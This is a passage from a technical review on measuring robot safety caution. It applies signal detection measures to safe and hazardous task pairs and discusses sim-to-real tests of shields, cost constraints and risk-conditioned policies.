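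Experiments can shift the criterion (c) with little effect on sensitivity (d′). Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same safe and unsafe requests under different background instructions. Every model was more willing to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing (average c of 0.30) than when they stressed answering (0.55). The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. A higher refusal rate on dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the refusal rate on safe requests is also known.

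### Applying the measures to π0

Chen and colleagues don't report d′ or c. We calculated the values here from π0's attempt rates, counting every episode without an attempt as holding back.

On the outlet task, π0 made no attempt in 7% of episodes on either twin. So H = F = 0.07, which gives d′ = 0 and c ≈ 1.48. By this measure, π0 didn't distinguish the socket from the harmless slot at all, and it was very ready to act on both. On the microwave task, H = 0.35 and F = 0.16, so

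d′ = −0.39 − (−0.99) ≈ 0.61 (before rounding)

c = −½ · (−0.39 − 0.99) ≈ 0.69

If the episodes are independent and there were 150 of each kind, the 95% interval for d′ is about 0.3 to 0.9 on the microwave task and −0.4 to 0.4 on the outlet task. The microwave result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The language models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested averaged a d′ above 2.

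When π0 had to hand an object to a baby, it attempted both the safe and hazardous versions in every episode. The formulas for d′ and c don't work here because z(0) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a correction from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that adds half an episode to each count. This gives d′ = 0 and c ≈ 2.7, though the value of c then depends mostly on the number of episodes.

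Chen and colleagues also used the benchmark to test a separate vision-language model as a shield that could stop the robot before it committed. Given the instruction and a camera image, the shield flagged 83% of hazardous scenes and 14% of safe ones. Given only the instruction, it flagged 92% and 25%. By the same formulas, d′ is about 2.1 in both cases, and c falls from 0.06 to −0.35 when the image is removed. The image therefore seems to have made the shield less likely to flag scenes of either kind without making it better at telling them apart, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that the image improves precision.

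### How clumsiness distorts the result

An episode recorded as having no attempt may be one in which the robot tried to reach the object and missed. If a hypothetical robot declines 50% of hazardous tasks and 10% of safe ones, its d′ is 1.28 and its c is 0.64. If it also fails to reach the object in 30% of the episodes in which it tries, it is recorded as making no attempt in 65% of hazardous episodes and 37% of safe ones, so d′ falls to 0.72 and c to about −0.03. Its judgement hasn't changed, but by these measures it seems worse at recognising hazards and readier to hold back.

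Dividing the hazardous attempt rate by the safe one removes this error. The invented robot attempts hazardous tasks 0.56 times as often as safe ones whether or not its aim is poor (50/90 or 35/63). For π0, the ratio is 1.00 on the outlet task and 0.77 on the microwave task. The ratio is worth reporting next to d′.

The ratio doesn't help if misses are more common in one version, for example because an egg is harder to find or reach than the object in the safe version. Some evidence suggests that the two microwave versions differ in difficulty. VLA-Adapter attempted the hazardous one slightly more often than the safe one (61% against 58%) and committed almost as often (24% against 28%), yet its success rate was 3% instead of 15%. Reluctance to start can't explain that drop. The final step is probably harder in the hazardous version, which makes it more likely that other steps are too. The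 d′ of 0.61 for π0 is therefore weak evidence of caution.

Defining holding back by a later event makes the problem worse. π0's criterion on the microwave task is −0.81 if holding back means not committing, and −1.20 if it means not succeeding. The same episodes that made π0 look ready to act now make it look very reluctant, because every fumble counts as restraint. Attempts are the least misleading of the three events for π0 trained only on safe tasks. After refusal training, attempts are a poor choice and commitments are more informative, because the demonstrated refusals begin by moving towards the objects and can count as attempts.

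Engineers could also record whether the arm moved at all. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a "non-start" only if the arm moves less than 5 centimetres, touches nothing and completes nothing. A robot that reaches for an object and misses has usually moved much further than that, so engineers would not mistake the miss for caution.

Their results also suggest that c may not describe a threshold in these robots. They gave six fine-tuned policies an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every episode. Five of the policies went on to complete some task in the scene in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. The training data paired every input with a demonstrated movement. A policy trained this way may attempt both twins because it never learned to stay still,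 no matter how well it detects the danger.

### Reading a sensitivity of zero

A policy could also have a d′ of zero because it makes little use of the words that identify the hazard. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone completed 44.6% of a set of simulated tasks, while one that also received instructions completed 47.8%. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two recent models reacted strongly to directional words and to an empty instruction, but much less to an instruction that named an absent object. Still, π0 completed the hazardous twins almost as often as the safe ones, so it must have used some information about the target, unless the scene offered only one obvious thing to do.

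A graded measure could show more than a count of attempts. Dong and colleagues ask language models about the same tool in two situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that does not distinguish the situations leans towards "yes" equally strongly in both, while a merely permissive model may answer "yes" to both but lean towards it more strongly for the dry room. For a robot, the graded measure might be the speed at which the arm approaches an object. If π0 approached the socket more slowly than the slot, it would be responding to the difference even if it attempted both equally often.

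A d′ above zero is also ambiguous, because the models had practised the safe tasks but had never seen the hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute some of π0's failures to harder, unfamiliar conditions. A third version of each task that is equally unfamiliar but harmless, such as putting an egg-sized bread roll in the microwave, would help separate caution from a reaction to unfamiliarity. If the robot hesitates over the roll as often as over the egg, it is reacting to unfamiliarity.

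Low success rates on safe tasks also make it harder to infer that a model is refusing when it fails the hazardous version. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 7% of safe episodes, so its failure on a hazardous task is almost no evidence of refusal. Even π0 failed nearly two-thirds of the time on safe tasks. Success on the safe version shows that a model can sometimes perform the movement, but not that it would have succeeded in any given hazardous episode.

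Pairs for physical hazards need more care. In one *SafeStage* task (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can for support. The robot has committed once it moves the can in a way that could make the bottle fall, and grasping the can doesn't count. A safe version could have the same bottle standing on its own. But to complete the original task safely, the robot must first deal with the bottle, which takes a skill that the safe version doesn't test. If the robot knocks the bottle over in the original task, it may have ignored the danger or been unable to deal with it.

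### Running the same pairs in simulation and on hardware

Chen and colleagues also tested π0 on a physical Franka arm, with five pairs and 100 trials for each instruction. They replaced the real dangers with harmless stand-ins, including an unplugged power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin for the baby. After training on safe tasks alone, the robot succeeded in 46.0% of safe trials and 39.6% of hazardous ones. After refusal training, the figures were 47.4% and 0.4%.

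Only the second policy could have lost much caution in a move from simulation, because the first hardly distinguished the safe and hazardous versions even in simulation. The refusals seem to have largely persisted on hardware, with 2 hazardous completions in 500 trials, but the published hardware rates cover only success. An experimenter also noted from video whether the arm had begun the hazardous movement, and those counts would show whether some apparent refusals were stalled attempts.

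To measure what changes between simulation and hardware, engineers would run one policy with fixed weights on the same task pairs in both. They would match the starting positions and record attempts and commitments in the same way. *DREAM* (2026) used a similar procedure for ordinary tasks, running the same trained policies in a simulated copy of the scene and on the robot, with matched object positions and identical success criteria. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation, but the three types of policy ranked in the same order in both.

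Success rates can shift between simulation and hardware even when the simulator preserves the comparisons that matter. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes judging simulators mainly by whether they preserve policy rankings and the pattern of failures under each kind of change to the scene. The difference in results between the safe and hazardous versions of a task could be treated as one such pattern.

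The following attempt rates are invented. In simulation, the policy attempts 90% of safe tasks and 30% of hazardous ones, and the other rows are three possible results on hardware:

| | Safe | Hazardous | Hazardous ÷ safe | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Hardware: misses a third of objects | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Hardware: difference mostly lost | 90% | 85% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
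| Hardware: readier to act on both | 97% | 53% | 0.55 | 1.81 | 0.98 |

When the robot misses a third of objects, attempts fall by the same proportion on the safe and hazardous versions, which suggests lost skill. If the robot had instead become more reluctant in general, attempts would fall by a larger proportion on the hazardous version. With d′ still at 1.81, a fall to 60% on safe tasks would come with a fall to about 6% on hazardous ones, because the hazardous episodes already lie closer to the threshold for holding back.

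When the difference mostly disappears, the robot can start the safe task as well as before but treats the hazardous one almost the same way. This result best fits the phrase "lost caution". It doesn't show whether the robot has stopped recognising the hazard or recognises it and acts anyway, so evaluators could still mistake a robot like A in the corridor for one like B.

When the robot becomes more likely to attempt both the safe and hazardous versions, hazardous attempts rise from 30% to 53% even though sensitivity is unchanged. Since the weights are the same, this change would have to come from real camera images making every scene look less dangerous to the policy. Counting only hazardous attempts would not distinguish this result from the previous one, but improving hazard recognition would do little here because the robot's recognition is already intact.

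Small hardware tests would detect only the largest of these changes. With 30 episodes of each twin on the real arm, a d′ of 1.81 would be uncertain by about ±0.8. That is precise enough to detect that the difference between the twins has mostly disappeared, but not to distinguish a robot that misses a third of its objects from one whose sensitivity hasn't changed.

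## Experiments that remove or vary the caution

Engineers can keep the hazard fixed and vary the robot's caution, whereas paired tasks keep the policy fixed and vary the hazard. They might train a second policy without the cost limit, switch off a safety module, or adjust the risk setting that some policies take as an input. If the caution still works on hardware, removing it there should make the robot less safe.

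### Two policies, each in two worlds

In the basic design, engineers train one policy under a cost limit and another for reward alone, using the same simulator, network and amount of training. They then run both in simulation and on the robot. The policy trained for reward alone is the control. If the real world is harder than the simulator, the control's cost should rise too, and that increase suggests how much of the increase in the constrained policy's cost is unrelated to lost caution.

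The following costs are invented:

| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward alone | 30 | 45 |
| Trained under a cost limit | 10 | 25 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.8 |

Both costs rise by 15 from simulation to hardware. The constraint still prevents 20 units of cost, so it has lost none of its effect if the effect is measured as a difference. It has lost a good deal if the effect is measured as a ratio, because the unconstrained policy's cost is three times the constrained policy's in simulation but only 1.8 times on hardware.

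The right scale depends on how the real world causes the extra cost. The difference is appropriate if hardware adds the same amount for every policy, as might happen if a sensor fault occasionally made any robot bump into something. The ratio is appropriate if hardware multiplies the existing risk. If a slick floor makes every close pass 50% more likely to end in a collision, 30 becomes 45 and 10 becomes 15. The constrained policy's actual cost of 25 is then 10 more than the floor would produce. Engineers should choose the scale before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick the verdict they prefer.

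Some results would lead to the same conclusion on either scale. With the unconstrained cost at 45, a constrained cost above 25 would mean less protection on both scales, and one below 15 would mean more. The choice of scale matters only between those values. A team could commit in advance to reporting lost protection only above 25 and preserved protection only at 15 or below.

Even a clear result would let the engineers draw conclusions only about protection, not caution, because better skill can also lower cost. They therefore need to measure the reward in all four cells too. They also need several policies of each kind, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce policies that behave quite differently. The change in the difference combines the errors of four averages. If all four are equally uncertain, its standard error is twice that of a single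 cell, which is a serious problem with few hardware trials.

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this design with a wheeled robot. Its risk-sensitive policy can choose actions by the average of their worst quarter of outcomes, while a standard policy uses the average of all outcomes. Both lose 10 units of reward for a collision, so the standard policy also has a reason to avoid them. In simulation, the standard policy averaged 1.76 collisions per episode and the risk-sensitive one 0.67. Each policy also drove a 53.7-metre course through a real office, once in each direction. The standard policy collided three times on the first run and twice on the second, and the risk-sensitive one had no collisions.

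The difference grew from about 1.1 collisions per run in simulation to 2.5 on hardware. The hardware ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The office differed from the simulated rooms, so the change in the difference doesn't mean much.

Much of the protection may have come from the new learning method rather than from caution. On the real course, the risk-sensitive robot took 107 and 114 seconds and the standard one 115 and 111, so avoiding collisions took no extra time. In simulation, the risk-sensitive policy had only 1.15 collisions per episode even when set to weigh all outcomes equally, so more than half of the improvement over the standard policy came with the new learning method, without any aversion to risk. Setting the policy to focus on the worst quarter of outcomes removed another 0.48 collisions per episode and cut the average reward from 459 to 404, which looks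 more like caution. An experiment that compares only the standard and risk-sensitive policies would not separate the effect of the learning method from that of caution.

In the race car tests, As and colleagues compared two ways of training under a cost limit, so neither policy was an unconstrained control.

### Switching off a shield

A shield is easier to remove than learned caution because engineers can switch it off without retraining. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, switched one off on a physical Stretch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. Their system, FEARL, splits the policy into a large controller, which interprets images and instructions, and a small network, which chooses whether to go forward or turn. The small network receives a short summary from the controller and distances to nearby obstacles from a laser scanner.

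The small network is simple enough for a verification program to analyse before the robot runs. For the hardware version, the program certified that the network would choose an allowed action, with a small tolerance for error, for 77.1% of the possible inputs. For the rest, the shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that break the rules.

The closest simulated results come from a version of the task in which the controller also had an overhead view of the arena. The hardware robot had only an instruction and its laser scanner, so the match is approximate:

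| | Success, shield off → on | Unsafe episodes, shield off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Hardware | 61.1% → 61.1% | 27.8% → 0% |

The hardware percentages correspond to 11 successes in 18 episodes both with the shield on and with it off, and to five collisions in 18 episodes with it off and none with it on. Chance alone would produce a collision split this uneven about one time in twenty. Taken at face value, the result shows that the shield was preventing the collisions and still worked after transfer.

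The shield seems to have prevented collisions without helping the robot reach its goal. In simulation, a collision ended the episode. If the same rule applied on hardware, the unshielded robot had 11 successes, five collisions and two other failures, while the shielded robot had 11 successes, no collisions and seven other failures.

This experiment shows that the shield provided the protection, but it is much weaker evidence about caution inside the learned policy. With the shield off, unsafe episodes rose from 1.3% in simulation to 27.8% on hardware. The policy may have misjudged distances or accepted more risk, or the task may have been harder without the overhead view. The shield's perfect record doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the shield blocks a forward move towards a nearby wall whatever the reason for the move. To study the policy's own caution, engineers would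 have to train it with and without its collision penalty and test both versions with the shield off.

A log of the shield's interventions would also help if it counted the same events in simulation and on hardware. In simulation, the shield replaced 0.12% of actions. On hardware, it was active on 7.8% of steps, but this figure may include steps on which it checked an action and allowed it. If it replaced actions on nearly that many steps, the learned policy was proposing unsafe actions far more often than in simulation.

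Collisions with the shield on would have counted against the claim that its protection transfers. A large drop in success would have suggested that the shield protects people mainly by stopping the robot from working. A similar drop occurred in simulation when Corsi and colleagues used SmolVLA, a small VLA model, as the controller. With the shield on, unsafe episodes fell from 2.7% to zero, but success also fell, from 80.1% to 68.2%. The shield must therefore have disrupted many episodes that would have ended safely without it.

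### Training with and without a cost constraint

Caution that a network has learned into its weights can't be switched off, so experiments have to compare policies that were trained differently. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a VLA model trained under a cost constraint with one trained by FLaRe, a method that uses only task reward. Both models controlled a simulated household robot. The cost counted events such as repeated collisions in tight corners, knocking over fragile objects and touching dangerous equipment.

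| Task | Success, reward alone → constrained | Cost per episode, reward alone → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% → 86.5% | 12.4 → 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% → 92.8% | 7.1 → 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% → 63.7% | 43.4 → 8.1 |

The constrained model was much safer than the model trained on reward alone, and slightly more successful on every task. A model already on the frontier of attainable safety and success can't improve on both, so the reward-only model must have been below it. Even if the small gains in success were due to chance, the reward-only model's extra unsafe behavior brought no visible benefit. The constraint therefore seems to have removed needless risk more than it added caution.

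Robots that finish sooner also have less time to break things, which could explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using unfamiliar goals and instructions that made almost every episode fail. The constrained model's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained on reward alone, largely because the latter kept colliding with things. Better task completion can't explain that gap, but better steering or inactivity could. Measuring how far each robot travelled would help rule out inactivity.

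In another comparison, the team kept the constraint but trained a model in simple one-room scenes without the awkward corners and fragile collections. On the full object-finding test, its cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9 and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. Both figures were worse, so the model had lost skill, regardless of any change in its caution. An engineer who compares constrained and unconstrained policies therefore has to train both in the same scenes, or the comparison will mix the effect of the constraint with the effect of the training scenes.

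These comparisons all took place in simulation, so they fill only one column of the four-cell table. If both models had similar costs on a real robot, that would be strong evidence that the learned protection does not transfer.

### A reward for keeping clear

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) describes a training comparison that looks more like movement along the frontier. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal past two pillars that it couldn't see. The pillars were always in about the same place, so the arm could learn from experience to avoid them. One set of policies lost reward only for touching a pillar. Another set also lost reward for coming within 8 centimetres of one, and the penalty grew as the distance shrank.

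At the end of training, the policies with the extra term had no collisions and reached 93.5% of goals, while those without it had a 4.0% collision rate and reached 99.0%. In the main tests, the policies with the term took paths about 19% longer. The term seems to have made the policies safer but somewhat slower and less successful.

The policies did not have to miss goals to avoid collisions, though. Hao also trained policies with TD3, a different learning algorithm, and without the extra term. These reached every goal without a collision when the pillars were the same size as in training. The policies that reached 93.5% of goals were therefore below the frontier, at least if reward means reaching goals. Most of the goals they missed were at the far edge of the workspace, and Hao did not establish why. At least part of what looks like caution in the original comparison is therefore a lack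 of skill.

The extra room became useful when Hao made the pillars thicker. This gives a complete four-cell table, with thicker pillars in place of hardware. The figures are the share of episodes with a collision, for policies trained with the original algorithm:

| | Pillar radius 30 mm, as in training | Pillar radius 55 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra term | 6.5% | 90.4% |
| With the extra term | 0% | 5.3% |

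Adding 25 millimetres to the pillars' radius raised the protective difference from 6.5 to about 85 percentage points. The policies' behaviour didn't change, because the arm couldn't see the pillars and followed the same path to a given goal however thick they were. Policies trained without the extra term passed within about 10 millimetres of the original pillars, so the thicker ones blocked their paths. Policies trained with the term kept about 48 millimetres away and still had room to pass.

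A change in the difference between two policies is therefore weak evidence that either has become more or less careful, because the shape of the new environment can account for all of it. Engineers who repeat the design on hardware should measure distances to obstacles as well as collisions. A fall in the clearance the robot tries to keep would suggest a change in behaviour, but a shorter distance caused by taking the same path past a larger obstacle would not.

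The TD3 policies without the extra term had a perfect record with the original pillars, but with the thickest ones they reached only 5.1% of goals safely. A test in the training environment would have rated them above the policies that kept their distance. Only a fixed margin protected the policies that kept their distance, and the arm did not widen it for thicker pillars.

Hao also multiplied the collision penalty by 25 and by 50, without the extra term. At 25 times, the arm still kept only about 10 millimetres away. At 50 times, it averaged 17 millimetres, and only two of ten training runs produced a policy that safely reached at least half the goals past the thickest pillars. A penalty for contact is the same whether the arm is 1 millimetre from a pillar or 50 millimetres away, so raising it gives the policy little reason to leave more room. An experiment that varies only the collision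 penalty may therefore find no effect on the robot's margins, even if another change to the reward would easily widen them.

### Removing a safety layer after training

Engineers can also train a policy with a safety layer and then switch the layer off. If the robot stays safe, the policy may have learned to respect the constraint without help. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated drone in *CALOS*. To keep the drone from tilting more than 60 degrees, their safety layer adjusts the turning forces that the policy requests. After training, they switched the layer off and concluded that the policy had "internalized" safe behaviour.

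The published evidence for this is how closely the drone followed its course. With the layer off, the policies trained with it strayed from the training path by an average of 6 to 7 centimetres, compared with 16 centimetres for a policy trained without it. On a circular path that none of the policies had been trained on, the figures were about 4 and 17 centimetres. The policies trained with the layer also had higher average reward. These results measure skill, and the paper does not report how many tilt violations occurred with the layer off.

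A drone with no caution, meaning one that gives no weight to the 60-degree tilt limit, would still stay far inside that limit if it followed the circular path perfectly. The path has a radius of 1 metre, and the drone travels at 1.777 radians per second, which requires a sideways acceleration of 1.777² × 1, or about 3.2 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, a drone produces this by tilting about 18 degrees, because the tangent of the tilt is 3.2/9.8.

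A better test would start the drone well off course, where tilting steeply could help it get back. Cesareo and colleagues ran this test, but for the policies trained with the layer, they report violations only with the layer on. Those two policies rolled as far as 72 and 100 degrees, mostly in brief violations while correcting the initial error, while the policy trained without the layer reached 117 degrees. Repeating the test with the layer off would show whether the policies trained with it had learned the limit. If they tilted past 60 degrees as often as the policy that never had the layer, they would have learned to fly better without learning the limit.

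The tracking errors are almost identical with the layer on and off, which is some evidence that the trained policy rarely needs correction on ordinary paths. But a policy that hadn't learned to stay within the tilt limit would also rarely need correction on a path that never requires a steep tilt.

### Changing the cost limit

Removing the caution altogether allows only one comparison. Varying it in steps shows how much reward the robot gives up for each reduction in cost, and whether more caution keeps having an effect. Zhang and colleagues trained their object-finding model under three cost limits, set at 10%, 20% and 50% of the cost of the model trained on reward alone:

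| Cost limit | Measured cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 82% |
| 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| 5.8 | 5.9 | 87% |

Tightening the limit from 5.8 to 2.3 lowered the cost by 4 units and reduced success by about one percentage point. Tightening it again lowered the cost by less than 1 unit and reduced success by about four points. This fits the concave frontier that Paternain and colleagues describe. Greater safety does seem to have reduced the strictest model's success somewhat, unlike that of the constrained model in the earlier comparison.

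Engineers could run all three models on a real robot to check whether a stricter limit still gives a lower cost, as it should. If all three had about the same cost on hardware, either the differences that training produced would have disappeared, or a hazard that none of the models could handle would have hidden them. The reward-only model would help to distinguish these explanations. If its cost was also about the same, a shared hazard would be more likely. If its cost was much higher, that would show that training with a limit still gave some protection but that the exact limit no longer mattered.

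### One policy with a risk setting

Separate models may differ for reasons unrelated to the limit. A cleaner test uses a single network that takes the risk setting as an input, so an operator can change the setting without changing the weights.

A common method trains a second network to predict the whole range of rewards that could follow from the robot's situation, instead of only the average. The risk setting determines how heavily bad outcomes count. Suppose a robot that tries to climb a step has a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of falling and losing 20, while standing still earns nothing. Climbing earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so a risk-neutral robot climbs. A risk-averse robot might average only the worst quarter of outcomes, which are the 10% in which it falls and another 15% in which it succeeds. That average is (0.10 × −20 + 0.15 × 10)/0.25 = −2, which is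 worse than the 0 for standing still, so the robot does not climb.

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a policy on a real four-legged robot called ANYmal. Their version reweights all outcomes, making bad ones count as if they were more likely, rather than ignoring the good ones. They commanded the robot to walk up steps of two heights and recorded whether it refused, tried and failed, or succeeded. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

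| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm step: refused / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

The robot refused the high step in six of seven tries when set to be risk-averse and in none of seven when set to neutral. The robot, the weights and the step were the same, so the setting must have made the difference, and seven tries each are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Under the risk-averse setting, the robot also refused the high step more often than the low one, so it was responding to the danger as well as to the setting. This is good evidence that some responsiveness to risk survived the move to hardware.

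All three settings had a success rate of zero on the high step, so the study had to record refusals separately to find any effect there. Because no setting could climb the step, the refusals gave up no successes. Refusing was the right decision even if only finishing the task mattered, provided that the robot could have predicted its failure.

The low step shows that the risk setting can also change skill. The risk-seeking robot climbed it five times out of eight and failed three times. The risk-averse robot climbed it twice and failed four times, so it succeeded less often without failing less often. Boldness may work better on a step of that height. The reverse held on steep stairs in simulation, where the risk-averse robot walked down slowly and safely every time and the risk-seeking one usually fell. Changing the setting therefore doesn't always move the robot along a fixed frontier,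 because each setting produces a different way of walking.

Schneider and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulation, where the robot fell less often under risk-averse settings but followed speed commands less closely. They didn't publish refusal counts for simulated steps of 27 and 41 centimetres, so the hardware result shows that the robot still responds to the setting, but not whether it responds as strongly as it did in simulation.

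In Choi and colleagues' office test, risk-sensitive robots had no collisions in four runs at more cautious settings and two in four runs at less cautious ones. This difference is also in the expected direction, but two collisions are too few to show much.

If a robot behaved the same at every setting on hardware, that would be evidence against the claim that responsiveness survived, but only where the settings could have made a difference. The neutral and risk-seeking robots had identical results on the high step because both tried to climb it and neither could, but their results differed on the low step. Engineers therefore need hazards of moderate difficulty, and should first check in simulation that the setting has an effect. Choi and colleagues trained another policy with an adjustable collision penalty. With the same narrow field of view, doubling the penalty from its standard value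 left simulated collisions at about 1.6 per episode. If the same change had no effect on hardware, that would not show whether responsiveness had transferred.

A caution setting that still works on hardware also doesn't show that the robot is as safe as it was in simulation. Suppose three settings give costs of 5, 10 and 20 in simulation and 15, 20 and 30 on hardware. Changing the setting still changes the cost by as much as it did in simulation, but if the limit is 10, the robot now exceeds it even at the most cautious setting.

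### When the most cautious robot stops moving

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained separate policies for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. One had to maintain its performance in the worst 5% of outcomes, another in the worst 25%, and a standard policy considered only the average. On real terrain, the amount of caution that worked best depended on the ground:

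| Policy | Success on a ramp | Success on rough turf | Time to climb the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 55% | 85% | 19.0 s |
| Worst 25% | 70% | 60% | 12.5 s |
| Average only | 30% | 55% | 7.4 s |

The most cautious policy was the most likely to stay upright on turf with soft cones hidden beneath it. On the ramp, it took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of attempts. In faster tests, it sometimes stood still when commanded to go forward, for example when a foot was caught in a hidden cone.

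A robot that stops on a ramp may be avoiding a risk, or it may be unable to climb with such short steps. A trapped foot seems more like a sign of inability. All three policies succeeded on every run over flat ground, which shows that the most cautious one could walk but not whether it could climb. A bolder policy's success doesn't show that the most cautious one could have climbed, because the policies were separate networks.

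With a single network, engineers could raise the risk setting and see whether the robot then climbed. ANYmal climbed the low step at a riskier setting, so its failure to climb at the risk-averse setting was probably not due purely to inability. This isn't certain, since a network can have an ability at one setting that it lacks at another.

On a simulated 20-degree slope, the standard policy earned the most reward. On the real ramp, it had the lowest success rate, and it often failed because it lost its balance after an unexpected contact. The measures and the slopes differed, so these results don't strictly show that the ranking reversed, but an engineer who chose a risk level from the simulated slope might have chosen badly.

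### Changing the sensors without leaving simulation

Changing what a simulated robot observes can reproduce part of the move to hardware. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first trained a "teacher" policy that received exact heights of nearby surfaces, which a real robot wouldn't have. They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher's actions using depth-camera images. Both policies took a risk setting as an input.

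In a navigation task, the student earned less reward than the teacher, but the gap was roughly the same at every risk setting. Groom and colleagues count this as a successful transfer of risk-aware behaviour, which assumes that the gap should be measured as a difference. Measured as a ratio, a constant gap would be larger where the reward was small. In a difficult picking task, risk-averse settings gave the student better results in its worst fifth of attempts, while risk-seeking settings gave a higher average. The student therefore still responded to risk without a perfect view of the world. The effect weakened at the most extreme settings, so testing only the two ends of the range could underestimate it.

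Some newer robots choose their own risk setting while they run. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes systems that become more conservative when an obstacle is near or when their predictions are uncertain, and notes that these signals may miss hidden dangers. If a real sensor fails to register an obstacle, such a robot might choose a less cautious setting than it did in simulation, even though its response to each setting is unchanged. Engineers can check for this by recording the settings the robot chooses, then repeating the test with the setting fixed at its simulated value. If the extra violations disappear, the fault is probably in how the robot chooses the setting.

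## Tracing a violation to sensing, dynamics or control

When a robot picks the wrong risk setting, the fault lies at one identifiable point. Engineers can look for a similar point in another robot by tracing a single collision through its sensing, dynamics and control.

Suppose a delivery robot hits a chair in a corridor. To avoid the chair, it had to detect it, predict a collision, choose to brake or turn, and carry out that command. Any of these steps could have failed:

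| Step | Example of failure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The policy never registers the chair | Disputed |
| Prediction | It registers the chair but expects to miss it | Lost skill |
| Choice | It expects a collision and keeps going | Possibly lost caution |
| Motion | It brakes, but the wheels skid | Lost skill if a better policy would have allowed for the skid, otherwise a harder world |

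Even a robot that predicts a collision and keeps going may not have lost caution. It may have predicted the collision too late to stop, or braking may reduce its reward more on the real floor than it did in simulation.

The missed chair is the hardest case to classify. As with the glass door, the miss points to lost skill if the camera data contained some trace of the chair, and to a harder environment if it didn't. But the robot could have avoided the chair without detecting it by slowing down while its view was poor, as a careful driver does in fog. So a missed hazard could count as lost caution if the robot detected that its view was poor and kept driving at full speed.

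### Labels and tests

Researchers often locate failures by reviewing recordings. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), reviewers replayed logs and video and assigned each failed trial to its earliest causal error. *Mind2Act World* (2026) instead assigns each failure to the first error from which the robot could not recover. It counts grasping the wrong object as a reasoning error and dropping the right one as an execution error, but describes this as a classification, not a causal test. A robot that misjudges its distance from a chair may also have brakes too weak to avoid hitting it even if the robot had judged the distance correctly.

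*VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, records whether a model names the obstacle correctly and whether its predicted movements succeed. Llama-3.2-11B named the obstacle but failed to navigate in 16.7% of cases. It may have planned badly, or it may have known what the obstacle was without knowing where it was. The published figures imply that it succeeded in 21% of the cases where it named the obstacle correctly and 26% of those where it didn't, so naming the obstacle correctly had no visible benefit for its movements.

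Finding a cause takes an experiment that changes one step and leaves the others alone.

### Supplying true positions

To test sensing, engineers can replace the robot's estimate of an obstacle's position with the true position, which a motion-capture system can measure on hardware. If the collisions stop, poor position estimates were causing them. If they continue, the cause is at least partly in a later step.

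This requires a robot that produces a separate position estimate, which can then be replaced. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) removed perception differences from a modular driving system to isolate the effect of the vehicle's physical response. It could not do the same for an end-to-end system, which uses one network to turn images into driving commands. Most VLA models have the same limitation.

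*SWEEP-Bench* (2026) tests robot models on moving conveyor belts. All four models tested with the belt's speed as an extra input performed better with it. The researchers then replaced the true speed with an estimate from two camera frames taken 0.1 seconds apart, without retraining the policies. Most of the improvement remained, so the camera images had contained the necessary information. By the definition used here, the original shortfall was a lack of skill rather than a limit of the sensors.

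Delays can make the result of this test ambiguous. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an unmodelled time offset in a moving robot can look like a misaligned sensor. If a robot drives towards a chair at 1.2 metres per second using camera data that is 0.1 seconds old, the chair is 12 centimetres closer than the data suggest. Motion-capture positions would correct both the delay and any error in the camera's alignment. To tell these apart, engineers could delay the motion-capture positions by 0.1 seconds.

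### Replaying the robot's commands

To test the motion step, engineers can record the actions a policy commands on hardware and replay them in simulation. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, measure the difference as the offline trajectory error:

OTE(π) = the average of |q_sim − q_real|

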